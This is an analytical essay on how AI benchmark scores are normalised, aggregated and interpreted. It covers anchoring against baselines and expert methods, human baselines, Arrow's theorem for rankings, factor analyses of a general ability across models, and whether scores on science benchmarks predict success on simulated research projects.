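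An agent receives a description of the problem and between 0.1 and 12 gigabytes of data. It works without internet access for up to an hour and submits predictions or, on some tasks, a program. Software scores the submission on data the agent has not seen. Each scoring rule builds on the measure researchers in the field use to compare methods, and all scores lie between 0 and 1. In the Higgs task, for example, the agent estimates a range for the strength of a signal. Narrow ranges that miss the true value too often score worse than wider ones that contain it.

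The lower anchor, b, is the score of a submission that uses no knowledge of the field, such as the same middling guess for every case. The upper anchor, e, comes from reproducing a published method. Avanesyan and colleagues got both by running code that they released with the benchmark, not by copying numbers from papers. They also wrote the expert solutions without consulting the scoring code, so that these would not be tuned to it. A model's position between the anchors is

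position = (s − b) / (e − b)

The last column of this table applies the formula to a raw score of 0.30 on each task:

| Task | What the agent has to do | b | e | Position of 0.30 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New-physics search | find rare unusual collisions without labelled examples | 0.327 | 0.912 | −5% |
| Higgs uncertainty | give a reliable range for a signal's strength | 0.400 | 0.687 | −35% |
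| Top tagging | recognize sprays of particles from top quarks | 0.063 | 0.884 | 29% |
| Dark Machines | flag unusual collisions after training on ordinary ones | 0.003 | 0.221 | 136% |
| Stokes inversion, simulated | infer the Sun's magnetic field from simulated light | 0.009 | 0.624 | 47% |
| Stokes inversion, real | do the same with real observations | 0.000 | 0.598 | 50% |
| Supernova classification | recognize one type of supernova from its changing brightness | 0.421 | 0.849 | −28% |
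| Autism classification | predict a diagnosis from brain scans made at new sites | 0.000 | 0.312 | 96% |
| Model identification | tell which equations produced simulated brain activity | 0.000 | 0.900 | 33% |
| Digital twins | predict how a simulated brain responds to an intervention | 0.100 | 0.715 | 33% |
| Parameter recovery | infer the hidden settings of a simulated brain | 0.125 | 0.515 | 45% |
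| BOLD deconvolution | infer neural activity from blood-oxygen signals | 0.012 | 0.353 | 84% |

The same score of 0.30 is below the naive baseline in the new-physics search, close to the expert reference in autism classification, and well above the expert reference in Dark Machines. In autism classification, 0.30 is not a poor score, because 1.0 is out of reach. Scanners differ between sites, and the best published methods reach an AUROC of only about 0.75 when they have to work across sites.

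Avanesyan and colleagues still report raw scores next to the two anchors and do not use the converted score as their headline number. They argue that it loses information on tasks whose anchors are close together, which on STEMBench are the scientifically hardest ones. Their version of the formula also sets values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1. In Dark Machines, raw scores of 0.25 and 0.48 would then both become 1, although the second is nearly twice as high. Close anchors also magnify small differences. A change of 0.03 in the raw score moves a model by 14% of the distance between the anchors in Dark Machines, but by only 4% in top tagging.

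The claim about the hardest tasks mostly holds. On four of the five tasks with the closest anchors, none of the eight models tested reached the expert score on average. The exception is Dark Machines, where the anchors are closest of all and several models beat the expert.

The upper anchor in each field is one published method that runs on a single workstation, and better results are possible. If the team had picked a weak method in one field and a strong one in another, models would look more expert in the first. The midpoint between the anchors also depends on the scale used. In top tagging, part of the score depends on how many background events a method rejects for each one it wrongly accepts, measured on a logarithmic scale. Halfway between 100 and 10,000 is 1,000 on that scale but 5,050 on a linear one.

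### Other choices of anchors

*AI Research Preference Models* (2026) describes AIRS-Bench, a set of 20 machine learning tasks scored on a scale where 0 is the worst score any agent got and 1 is the best published result. Each score is first converted to −log₁₀ of its distance from the best possible value, so that going from 90% to 99% accuracy counts as much as going from 99% to 99.9%. Suppose the worst agent has 50% accuracy, the best published method has 95%, and the agent being scored has 90%. That agent scores 0.70, compared with 0.89 without the logarithmic conversion. If another agent with 10% accuracy is then added, the 90% agent's score rises to 0.76 although its accuracy has not changed.

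*MLS-Bench* (2026), which asks agents to invent machine learning methods, scores their results against established methods. The worst established method gets 0 and the best gets 0.5, so an agent that beats the best can score above 0.5.

Another approach is to convert scores into a quantity with the same unit on every task, as *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) does. It tests how well models choose experiments on eight AI research tasks, while a separate agent writes and runs the code. If an expert needs 20 hours of computing to reach a certain score and a model needs 10, the model's multiplier is 2. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37.

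They also calculated each model's final score on a scale where the naive baseline is 0 and the expert is 1. The final score doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no sign of acceleration. The computing multiplier of leading models, however, has doubled about every 3 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before then. Both measures come from the same runs, so whether progress has sped up depends on which measure is used.

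### Who sets the human baseline?

Many readers would find a comparison with people easier to understand than one with a published method. About a third of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed include such a human baseline. *HumanVQA* (2026) examined the reports on 101 benchmarks in a toolkit for testing models on images. Of these, 49 had a human baseline and 47 gave it as a number, but only one stated a time limit for the people who took the test. In *Position*, Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) conclude that existing human baselines are not rigorous or well documented enough to support the common claim that a model is "super-human".

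The choice of people for the human baseline can change the result completely. On the full GPQA, experts scored 65% and skilled non-experts 34%, so a model that scored 60% would be at 92% of the expert baseline and 176% of the non-expert one. In a table that covers many fields, a baseline of specialists compares the model with a whole panel rather than one person, since no physicist would also do well on the medical questions. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) instead proposes a representative sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school. That suits a test of general abilities, but on most of STEMBench such a sample would probably score no higher than the naive baseline.

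Human baselines also depend on time, tools and incentives. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 people with research experience directly related to their tasks, many from leading AI companies, and paid each to spend 4 to 16 hours reading about the field before starting. The experts then had the same limits as the models (40 hours on one graphics processor within 120 hours overall) and the same agent to write their code, but they weren't allowed to use AI to design experiments or interpret results. In *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests whether a model can build AI agents, two people attempted each task with a soft limit of four hours and could use Claude Opus 4.8 as an assistant. Both baselines are useful, but the first measures experts choosing experiments on their own and the second measures people working with AI, so they shouldn't appear in one column headed "human".

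The rule for combining people's scores also differs. Jaffe and Sherburn used the best expert attempt on each task, with an average of three experts per task, but averaged each model's scores over six runs. If experts' scores follow a bell curve, the best of three is typically 0.85 standard deviations above the average expert, and the best of ten is 1.54 above. Taking the best attempt makes the baseline harder for a model to beat, which strengthens the result for Opus 5.5. But if one field has three experts per task and another has ten, this rule would make models look weaker in the second field even if the experts were equally good.

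*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of dangerous chemical and biological abilities, asks developers to state how many people took the test, how they were recruited, what conditions they worked under, and how their test differed from the model's. These details would settle much of the uncertainty in a table comparing models on scientific tasks. They wouldn't help if the test itself is flawed, as with the chest X-ray questions on which a text-only model beat radiologists.

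### When means and ranks disagree

Suppose that all these problems are solved and three models have comparable scores in five fields. The numbers are invented:

| | Mathematics | Physics | Chemistry | Biology | Medicine | Mean score | Mean rank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model A | 71 | 66 | 61 | 56 | 31 | 57 | 1.4 |
| Model B | 70 | 65 | 60 | 55 | 65 | 63 | 1.8 |
| Model C | 60 | 58 | 50 | 50 | 52 | 54 | 2.8 |

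Model A wins by rank because it comes first in four fields, each time by a single point, but Model B has the higher mean score because it is far better in medicine. Similarly, on STEMBench, Claude Opus 5 has the highest score on five of the twelve tasks but does not have the highest mean in any of the three fields.

A low score in one field lowers a geometric mean, which multiplies n scores and takes the nth root, more than it lowers an ordinary mean. *MLS-Bench* uses a geometric mean within each task so that a method can't make up for failing in one setting by doing very well in another. A single zero makes the whole result zero, so Jaffe and Sherburn count a complete failure as 0.01. A model that equals the expert on seven tasks and fails the eighth would then get 0.56, compared with 0.88 for an ordinary mean. With 0.001 instead, it would get 0.42, so the arbitrary choice of a small number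 has a large effect on the model's score.

### Arrow's theorem

If nobody can agree on a common scale, combining ranks seems the safest choice, because it needs no scale at all. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that every such method has a flaw. His theorem is about elections, but Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, apply it to benchmarks by treating the models as candidates and the tests as voters. With three or more models, no method of turning the tests' rankings into an overall ranking can meet all of these conditions:

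- It works for every possible combination of rankings.
- If every test ranks X above Y, so does the overall ranking.
- The overall order of X and Y depends only on how the tests rank those two.
- No single test always decides the result.

Zhang and Hardt give an example with nine tests, in which a fourth model, W, later joins three others:

| Tests | Ranking of three models | Ranking after W joins |
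| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 to 4 | X, Y, Z | X, Y, W, Z |
| 5 to 7 | Y, Z, X | Y, W, Z, X |
| 8 and 9 | Z, X, Y | Z, X, Y, W |

One common method ranks models by how many times each beats another across all the tests. In an example with nine tests and three models, X, Y and Z, X and Y tie with 10 wins each. Adding a fourth model, W, gives Y 19 wins and X 16 (printed as 17 in the paper), so Y moves ahead even though the order of X and Y is unchanged on every test. Majority voting avoids this by comparing two models at a time and favoring the one that wins on more tests, but it can leave no best model. In this example, X beats Y on six tests, Y beats Z on seven, and Z beats X on five.

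Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, looked for both problems in published MMLU results. They ranked models within each subject by measures such as accuracy, speed and answer length. In 51 of the 57 subjects, they found three measures whose majority votes form a cycle. In 44, adding one model reversed the order of two others. They searched for such cases, so a table with measures fixed in advance would have fewer of them.

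The first condition of Arrow's theorem is that a method must work for any set of rankings, so a sound overall ranking is still possible for some sets. Gordienko and colleagues show that majority voting gives a consistent order if the rankings have certain patterns. In one such pattern, the models can be placed along a line so that, on each side of the top model in any ranking, models rank lower the further they are from it. For scientific tasks, the line might run from the models that are best at calculation, which would rank higher in mathematics, to those that know the most facts, which would rank higher in medicine. The researchers found this pattern across all 57 MMLU subjects for 41% of the combinations of models and measures they tried.

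### Diversity against stability

Averaging scores instead of ranks avoids Arrow's theorem but doesn't remove the instability. Zhang and Hardt measured the instability of seven benchmarks that average scores, none of them limited to science. A benchmark's *diversity* is 0 if all its tests rank the models in the same order and 1 if the orders are unrelated. To measure *sensitivity*, they replaced some of the correct answers in each test with random ones, and searched for how many to replace in each test to change the overall ranking most. Random answers shrink the gaps between models' scores on a test but, on average, leave the models in the same order.

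| Benchmark | Diversity | Share of model pairs that can switch places |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SuperGLUE | 0.13 | 12% |
| GLUE | 0.16 | 11% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 0.82 | 54% |

GLUE and SuperGLUE consist mostly of similar language tasks, while the Open LLM Leaderboard mixes common sense, mathematics and science. Across the benchmarks, diversity and sensitivity had a correlation of 0.96. The correlation was 0.61 for eleven benchmarks that combine ranks, where sensitivity was tested by adding weaker models.

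These are worst cases, and in some tests the search could replace up to 99% of the answers. When it had to keep at least half of them, it could reverse only 13% of the pairs on the Open LLM Leaderboard. The experiment still matters for a table of scientific fields because shrinking the gaps between models on one test has the same effect on the average as giving that test less weight. Choosing anchors that are further apart also shrinks the gaps. Every conversion in this section therefore sets the weights of the fields, even if its designers didn't intend it to. If the fields rank the models differently, those weights can decide which model comes first.

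### One index or a profile?

A single index helps anyone who has to make one decision, such as which model to buy for a whole university. It also reduces the effect of luck. If the scores in twelve fields have independent errors and a standard error of 2.5 points each, their average has a standard error of 0.7. Developers also can't pick the fields where their model does well if the designers fix the weights before testing.

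The case for a profile, with a separate score for each field, is that few users need the average. A chemist gains nothing from a model's lead in astronomy. A combined score can also hide a failure, as Avanesyan and colleagues found with their own benchmark, STEMBench. An early version combined model identification, digital twins and parameter recovery in one weighted score, so a model's good result on one could mask its failure on another. After the first runs, the team split it into three tasks.

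Readers of a profile have to weigh the fields themselves, but sometimes this takes little work. In the invented table, model B beats model C in every field, so B is ahead under any set of weights. Whether A or B is ahead depends on the weight given to medicine. A leads B by 1 point in each of the other four fields and trails by 34 in medicine, so A has the higher weighted average only if medicine counts for less than 1/35 of the total, or about 3%. Someone who wants a model for pure mathematics could reasonably choose A, while a university with a medical school should choose B.

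## Do scores across fields show one general scientific ability?

If every field ranked the models in the same order, a single index would be easy to justify, because the same model would come first however the fields were weighted. A general scientific ability would produce roughly that pattern. In large, varied collections of models, scores in different fields are correlated, even more strongly than people's scores on different mental tests. But several other things could cause this correlation, and it looks much weaker among the leading models, the ones most readers want to compare.

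### From correlations to factors

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, with an average correlation of about 0.45 to 0.50. Since Charles Spearman's work in 1904, many psychologists have explained this with a general intelligence, known as g. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, looked for the same pattern in 591 language models and twelve tests. These are the correlations between four of the tests:

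| | Word problems (GSM8K) | Mathematics exams | History exam | Health exams |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Word problems | 1 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| Mathematics exams | 0.80 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| History exam | 0.68 | 0.80 | 1 | 0.94 |
| Health exams | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.94 | 1 |

Factor analysis tries to explain such a table with a few hidden quantities, called factors. With one factor, a model's standardized score on test i is

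z(i) = λ(i)·f + e(i)

where f is the model's position on the factor, λ(i) is the test's *loading* (how strongly the test depends on the factor), and e(i) is whatever is peculiar to the test. If the peculiar parts are unrelated to each other, the correlation between tests i and j should be λ(i)·λ(j).

Fitting one factor to the table by least squares gives loadings of 0.80 for word problems, 0.91 for mathematics exams, 0.90 for history and 0.98 for health. A squared loading is the share of a test's variance that the factor explains. The four squares average 0.81, so a paper would report that one factor explains 81% of the variance.

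The general factor alone predicts a correlation of 0.73 between the two mathematics tests and 0.88 between history and health, but the actual correlations are 0.80 and 0.94. For the other four pairs, the prediction is too high by 0.03 or 0.04. So there are also traces of two narrower factors, one for mathematics and one for factual knowledge.

Principal component analysis is similar to factor analysis, but it doesn't separate out the variance unique to each test. If every pair of p tests has correlation r, the first component explains (1 + (p − 1)r)/p of the variance, which is 75% for twelve tests at 0.73. A large share of variance explained therefore follows from the high correlations and isn't additional evidence.

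### What the main studies found

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) was the first study of this kind. It used models released between 2020 and early 2023, including GPT-3, and concluded that ability is not a single thing. Three factors, labelled comprehension, language modelling (predicting the next word) and reasoning, fitted best. With only 29 models for 27 tasks, the fit was poor.

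Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, ran a principal component analysis on the test scores of base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions. The first component was roughly a weighted average of all the tests, and the next two emphasized mathematics and code. They could also predict GPT-4's performance as an agent from the simple test scores of much weaker models, which suggests that the components reflect real abilities. Programming skill mattered most for that prediction, though, so much of it depended on a specific ability.

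Two later studies use far more models. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) analyses reasoning puzzles, and *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) analyses the subjects of the MMLU exam.

| Study | Models | Tests | Typical correlation | Variance explained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 language tasks | 0.56 (mean) | three factors, 82% |
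| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 8 benchmarks | not given | first component nearly 80%, first three about 97% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 tests, mostly from MMLU | 0.73 (mean) | general factor, 65.6% |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 reasoning puzzles | 0.64 (mean) | largest factor, 72% of the variance the tests share |
| Xie and colleagues | 4,272 | 56 MMLU subjects | 0.92 (median) | no comparable figure |

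The disagreement between one factor and three is smaller than it looks, because the same scores can support either description. Burnell and colleagues rotated their factors, a standard step that makes each task load mainly on one of them. Rotation spreads what all the tasks have in common across the three factors, so it shows up only as correlations between them (0.22 to 0.51).

Ilić and Gignac found a stronger general factor than the one in people, which usually explains 40–50% of the variance. They point out that their tests are narrower than a human intelligence test and much longer, and that long tests correlate better because luck affects their scores less. They had also dropped some questions on which the better models did no better than the others, which probably raised the correlations a little. They originally proposed four narrower abilities, taken from a theory of human intelligence,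 but these didn't fit the data, so they ended up with the general factor and one narrower factor for reading and knowledge.

### Which sciences go together

Only the MMLU study has enough subjects to compare individual sciences. Xie and colleagues used item response theory to estimate each model's ability in each subject, then defined a general trait as the ranking direction that lies closest, on average, to all 56 subjects. These are the rank correlations between the general trait and ten scientific subjects:

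| Subject | Correlation with the general trait |
| --- | --- |
| College biology | 0.997 |
| College medicine | 0.997 |
| Astronomy | 0.991 |
| High school chemistry | 0.984 |
| College chemistry | 0.964 |
| College physics | 0.928 |
| High school physics | 0.906 |
| High school mathematics | 0.886 |
| Abstract algebra | 0.847 |
| College mathematics | 0.442 |

The values near 1 are partly due to the method, which pulls each subject towards the general trait unless there is evidence against this. The correlations between raw scores aren't affected by this pull, and their median is still 0.92, with a range from 0.49 to 0.99.

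The order of the subjects is more informative than the exact values. Subjects that need more calculation differ more from the rest. College mathematics may stand out partly because these models were bad at it, so guessing made their ranking less reliable. A short test can't be the whole explanation, since college physics has the fewest questions (91) and still reaches 0.93. SuperGPQA found a similar split, with o3-mini beating GPT-4o in science and narrowly losing to it in medicine.

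The study's results also give reason to be cautious about interpreting the general trait as intelligence. Of its top 20 models, 17 belong to one series of fine-tuned models whose scores leaderboard users had already questioned. Xie and colleagues set possible contamination aside, but a model trained on the whole exam will improve in all 56 subjects at once, which looks the same as general ability in a factor analysis.

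For 2,589 of the 13,232 questions, the fitted chance of a correct answer didn't depend on ability. The models averaged 17.1% on these, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Either wrong answer keys or tempting wrong options would produce this result. Virology and college chemistry have an unusually large share of these questions.

Current indexes such as Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combine results from many benchmarks into one score per model. High correlations between benchmarks make such an index a reasonable summary of the models it covers, but anyone can compute one whether or not a single general ability exists.

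### Taking model size out of the scores

Large models tend to be better at everything, so a general factor might just reflect size. In the study by Ilić and Gignac, the general factor correlated at 0.54 with the number of parameters. Ruan and colleagues found an even closer link to training compute, which depends on both the number of parameters and the amount of training text. Within most model families, the logarithm of compute predicted more than 90% of the variation in the first component.

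Kearns, in a master's thesis at Oxford, tried to separate the two. The thesis uses scores from a public leaderboard of open models with under 1 billion to over 140 billion parameters. The scores cover 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, such as spotting sarcasm, answering questions about a table of penguins and keeping track of objects as people swap them. The thesis is about construct validity, which needs two kinds of evidence. Tests of the same ability should correlate with each other, and they should correlate less with tests of other abilities. If a mathematics test correlates as strongly with a history test as with another mathematics test, there is little reason to infer a separate mathematical ability.

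Kearns' *structured capabilities model* has two layers. For a model with n parameters,

ability(k) = w(k)·log n + u(k)

score(i) = Σ L(i, k)·ability(k) + e(i)

In the first line, size raises each ability by its own amount, w(k), and u(k) is how much better or worse a model is than its size predicts. The second line is ordinary factor analysis with five abilities, where e(i) accounts for the quirks of each test, such as an odd answer format. Older methods leave out one part or the other. A plain factor model has no size term, so the effect of size can show up as an ability. The scaling laws of Ruan and colleagues take their abilities from principal components, which have no e(i), so the quirks of the tests end up in the abilities.

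Kearns also transformed each score s to log((s − c)/(1 − s)), apart from some constants, where c is the score expected from guessing. On a test with two options per question, going from 0.90 to 0.97 then counts about as much as going from 0.75 to 0.90. This makes sense because the same gain in ability changes a score less when the score is near the guessing level or near perfect.

The results for three versions of the model were:

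| Version | Two largest factors (share of common variance) | Misfit (RMSEA) | AIC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raw scores, size left out | 72%, 16% | 0.088 | not comparable |
| Transformed scores, size left out | 41%, 37% | 0.062 | 222,038 |
| Transformed scores, size included | 41%, 36% | 0.068 | 218,743 |

Lower is better for both RMSEA and AIC. AIC weighs fit against the number of quantities the model has to estimate. Kearns concludes that the dominant factor in the first row was an illusion caused by size, and that including size removes it. The second row doesn't support this, because the factor had already split in two when the scores were transformed, before size was added. Adding size then changed the shares by at most one point. The comparison shows that whether one factor dominates depends on how the scores are scaled. The lower AIC in the third row means that size helps to predict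 the abilities, as expected.

Model size accounted for 47% of the variation in the dominant factor. When Kearns removed the part of each test score that size predicts, the average correlation between tests fell from 0.64 to 0.48, which is still about as high as the correlation between people's scores on different tests. The remaining correlation could reflect a general ability, or other things that parameter counts don't capture but that improve a model on every test, such as more or better training text.

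Kearns hid one test at a time, estimated the abilities from the other 18, and used the weakest 80% of models to predict how the strongest 20% would do on the hidden test. The average squared error, in transformed units, was 1.16 for the structured model, 1.47 for the principal components and 3.56 for size alone. Both sets of abilities predicted clearly better than size. The difference between them is not statistically significant (p = 0.64), and about 70% of it comes from one test, on the timing of events. Kearns used a t-test that ignores the pairing of the errors by test, but a paired test on the same numbers gives a p-value of about 0.18, which is still not significant.

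I think the two-layer design is right but still has little evidence to support it. Nobody has yet fitted it to tests from chemistry, biology or climate science, which could show whether scores in these fields have anything in common beyond the effect of model size.

### Leading models on research problems

Avanesyan and colleagues' results for eight leading models on STEMBench are harder to reconcile with a general scientific ability. Claude Opus 5 had the best score on five of the twelve tasks but did not lead any field. Gemini 3.1 Pro led on another five, and GLM 5.2 led on the other two. DeepSeek V4 Pro led particle physics with a mean score of 0.60, without having the best score on any single task. In neuroscience, Opus was the best model on two tasks and scored about zero on the other three.

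Gemini's means are even more uneven, at 0.84 in astrophysics and 0.32 in neuroscience, but both were the highest of all eight models. Neuroscience was simply the harder field, so the gap isn't evidence against a general ability. Factor analysis looks only at how models differ from each other, and a field that is hard for every model leaves the correlations unchanged. Some of the gap arises because the neuroscience tasks are also harder for human methods, with published expert methods averaging 0.69 on the astrophysics tasks and 0.56 on the neuroscience ones. Likewise, Song and colleagues' finding that leading models are strong and weak on the same tasks shows which tasks are hard, but not that a model that leads on one task will lead on another.

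A better measure comes from splitting up the variation in the 96 average scores (eight models on twelve tasks). Differences between tasks account for 60.5% and consistent differences between models for 11.5%. The remaining 28.0% is a mixture of models suiting particular tasks and luck. If no model were better overall, chance alone would still give the models a share of about 3%, so some of them probably are better across the board. How much better can be estimated by dividing each share by its degrees of freedom:

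M = 11.5/7 = 1.64, R = 28.0/77 = 0.36

average correlation between tasks ≈ (M − R)/(M + 11R) ≈ 0.23

That is far below the 0.73 that Ilić and Gignac reported. For these eight models, doing well on a particle physics task is a rather weak predictor of doing well in neuroscience.

Random variation between runs makes the estimate too low. Each average comes from only three runs, and 88 of the 288 runs scored exactly zero. If one particle physics run scores zero instead of 0.60, the model's mean for the field drops by 0.05, which is DeepSeek's entire lead over Opus. Many runs also hit the one-hour time limit, including 15 of DeepSeek's 36 but only 2 of Gemini 3.7 Flash's 36. Avanesyan and colleagues say that stable rankings will need more runs.

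The choice of models matters at least as much as luck. Suppose that models differ in general ability with a standard deviation of 10 points, and that each also has strengths in particular fields with a standard deviation of 5 points. The correlation between two fields is then

10² / (10² + 5²) = 0.80

If we keep only the leading models, whose general ability differs by just 3 points, the correlation falls to 3²/(3² + 5²), or 0.26, even though the models themselves haven't changed. The large studies include models from tiny to large, while STEMBench includes only strong ones, so their results are compatible. A general score can separate a weak model from a strong one in almost any field and still be a poor guide to which of two leading models is better at chemistry.

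### Other reasons why scores correlate

The models in these studies are also not independent of each other. About 98% of those in the MMLU study are variants that users made from a small number of base models. If a study tested a thousand slightly altered copies of each of two base models, one good at physics and biology and the other bad at both, the correlation between the two subjects would be close to 1, but it would rest on only two independent cases. Ilić and Gignac tried to remove near-copies and got similar results with 2,415, 1,599 and 591 models. However, their strictest filter compared the models' names and parameter counts, which doesn't show whether two models share a base.

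The models are also not a sample from a stable population. Kearns points out that companies may release only the models that did well in internal tests, and that the population of models changes much faster than a human one. So correlations between scores among models from 2024 may not hold among models from 2026.

Shared test formats raise correlations too. In the table of four tests, the mathematics exams correlate more strongly with the health exams (0.86) than with the word problems (0.80). Both sets of exams come from MMLU and have four options per question, while the word problems, from GSM8K, require a free answer. A model that has learned to handle multiple-choice questions gains in every subject that uses them. A test's subject is evidently a weak guide to which scores will agree. The lowest correlation in the study, 0.35, is between two short sets of questions from the same MMLU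 exam, elementary mathematics, and correcting for their low reliability raises it only to about 0.44.

Even a correlation free of all these problems wouldn't prove that a model has a single general mechanism. Suppose there are 100 unrelated skills, such as converting units or reading a formula, and every test uses a random 70 of them. Two tests will share 49 skills on average. If each skill varies equally among models and a score is the sum of the skills used, the correlation between two tests will average 49/70, or 0.70. Factor analysis would find a strong general factor even though the skills are unrelated. Burnell and colleagues mention that correlations between human abilities may arise in a similar way, because complex tasks need several abilities at once.

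This matters in practice because a general ability should carry improvement from one field to another. Comparisons between models can't establish that it does. Even if larger models are better at both organic chemistry and climate data, training a model on chemistry may not help it with climate data. Some evidence suggests that improvement in one task doesn't always carry over to another. Among the models Burnell and colleagues studied, instruction tuning correlated with better reasoning (0.44) but worse text prediction (−0.50). These models differed in other ways too, so the tuning may not have been the cause. A controlled test would train each copy of a model on a different science, then test it on the others.

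### Training every model before the test

Some disagreement between tests may come from differences in training. A model trained on many problems in a benchmark's style has an advantage over an equally able one that wasn't. One remedy is to train every model briefly on the task before testing it. Earlier researchers did this with solved examples and found that model rankings on related tests then agreed better. However, suitable examples are often unavailable, and the results can depend on which ones are used. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (Wang and Heckel, 2026), one model's score on a mathematics test varied by over 16 points depending on which of several collections supplied its 1,000 training examples.

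Wang and Heckel's own method needs only one solved example. The model first trains on that example by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, until it learns the expected format. It then answers each benchmark question many times, without access to the answer key, and is rewarded for answers that match its most common one. To check whether the method was just fitting the test, Wang and Heckel trained models on half of the questions and compared their scores on both halves, which were almost the same.

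Before this training, GSM8K and another mathematics benchmark, MathQA, ranked a set of open models quite differently, but afterwards the rankings were much more alike. The training also removed most of the difference between base models and versions that other teams had tuned for mathematical reasoning. Tuned versions of one 7-billion-parameter base model had led it by 27 points on average, and that lead nearly vanished. The 27 points come from scores in the original papers, so different test conditions may account for some of them. Versions of DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which had learned from a stronger model's answers, kept an advantage, so practice did not explain every gain.

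The most useful result for comparing scores across fields may come from medicine. On a test of clinical diagnosis, base models scored poorly at first but reached an accuracy comparable to doctors' after the same training. If a model has practised on thousands of mathematics problems and hardly any case histories, its scores will exaggerate how much more it knows about mathematics than medicine, because part of the gap comes from familiarity with the task.

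These experiments support the idea that two mathematics tests measure something in common once models have had equal practice. They don't show the same for mathematics and medicine, because the rankings that came to agree were all from mathematics benchmarks. Equal practice could even weaken the correlations between fields. If some models do well on every exam because they have had more training in answering exam questions, equal practice would remove that advantage and part of the general factor. Wang and Heckel's method could settle the question with fairly little work, since it needs only one solved example per benchmark. Someone would have to apply it to the same set of models in chemistry, biology, physics and earth science, then recompute the correlations.

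## Do benchmark scores predict success in research?

Benchmark scores could still be a poor guide to research even if equal practice brought scores from different fields into closer agreement. *Predictive validity* is how well a score forecasts later performance on real work. To measure it, researchers need test scores fixed in advance and an outcome from real work, such as a compound a chemist has made or a diagnosis that proved correct. They need to fix the scores first because someone who already knows which models succeeded can usually find a benchmark that ranks them in the same order.

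Researchers also need enough models or people to see a relation. Four models can finish in 24 different orders, so a useless test would still match the order of the outcomes exactly about 4% of the time. Noise makes this worse. If R is the reliability of a measurement (the correlation between two repeats of it), then

observed correlation = true correlation × √(R(test) × R(outcome))

Suppose the true correlation between benchmark scores and research success is 0.8. If the benchmark has a reliability of 0.9, and the measure of research success has a reliability of 0.5 because it depends on a few long projects, the observed correlation would be about 0.54. A study would need about 25 models to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The evaluations below that are most like real research cover four to nine models.

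### Eight simulated projects

Song and colleagues built eight research projects to go with the SDE questions. In each project, a model proposes candidates such as molecules or equations, and software scores them. The model then receives the scores and proposes new candidates. The team ran GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5-chat, which doesn't reason at length, on all eight projects, and other models on some.

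| Project | What the model proposes | What scores the proposals | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Retrosynthesis | a complete route to a target molecule | a database of reactions and a list of chemicals for sale | GPT-5 solved 53 of 100 targets, the best conventional program 83 |
| Molecule optimization | molecules that should act on a given protein | a scoring program | Claude Sonnet 4.5 beat the best conventional program on both main targets, GPT-5 did not |
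| Metal complexes | combinations of building blocks around a palladium atom | an approximate quantum calculation | three of the four models found the best of 1.37 million |
| Crystals | new crystal structures | a machine-learned model of energy | 55% of GPT-5's structures were stable, distinct and new |
| Proteins | mutated sequences | laboratory data for two proteins, computer models for three | average best score 0.87 for DeepSeek-R1, 0.75 for a simple evolutionary program |
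| Gene perturbation | 128 genes to alter in each of five rounds | records of an earlier experiment on human T cells | 83 hits each for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, 50 for GPT-5-chat |
| Equation discovery | a formula for how a system moves | fit to numerical data | DeepSeek-R1 fitted 59% of systems closely, the standard program PySR 14% |
| Ising model | an arrangement of up and down spins with low energy | an exact formula | only DeepSeek-R1 beat an evolutionary program |

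The search for metal complexes is the clearest case of models succeeding at research despite low scores on questions. A metal complex is a metal atom with molecules, called ligands, bound to it. Each model received 50 ligands and 20 complexes with their calculated properties, then proposed ten more complexes per round for up to 20 rounds. The goal was to find the complex with the highest polarisability, which is how easily an electric field distorts its electrons. GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 all found it within 100 proposals from each of five random starting sets, but GPT-5-chat never did. A set of 100 random guesses would have about a 1 in 13,700 chance of including the best complex.

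Yet no model had done well on the SDE questions about metal complexes. Song and colleagues conclude that a sense of which direction to search in matters more than exact knowledge of how structure determines properties. A simpler explanation is that the questions and the project need different knowledge. The questions, of which there were only 18, were about oxidation states, spin states and redox potentials. Polarisability tends to rise with a molecule's size, so a model could do well on the project by trying larger ligands and watching the scores, even if it couldn't answer any of the questions.

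In retrosynthesis, GPT-5 scored 0.85 on questions about single steps but did poorly in the project. The questions only required it to choose among a few options, while the project required it to write out every molecule and keep an accurate list of those it still needed to break down. In 22% of its steps it added an invalid SMILES string to the list, and in 28% it tried to break down a molecule that wasn't on the list. GPT-5 solved 53 targets, while GPT-4o, a much older model, solved 60. Song and colleagues ran each model only once, so the seven-target difference may be luck, but the gap between GPT-5 and the best conventional program is too large to be luck.

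Song and colleagues also list molecule optimization among the projects where good question scores carried over to research, but their detailed results are more mixed. On both main targets, GPT-5 had the lowest search score of the five language models tested and did worse than REINVENT, a conventional program. On a third target, GPT-5's ten best molecules were better than any other system's. The Ising model project fits the expected pattern better, since the language models did poorly both on it and on questions about condensed matter and quantum information.

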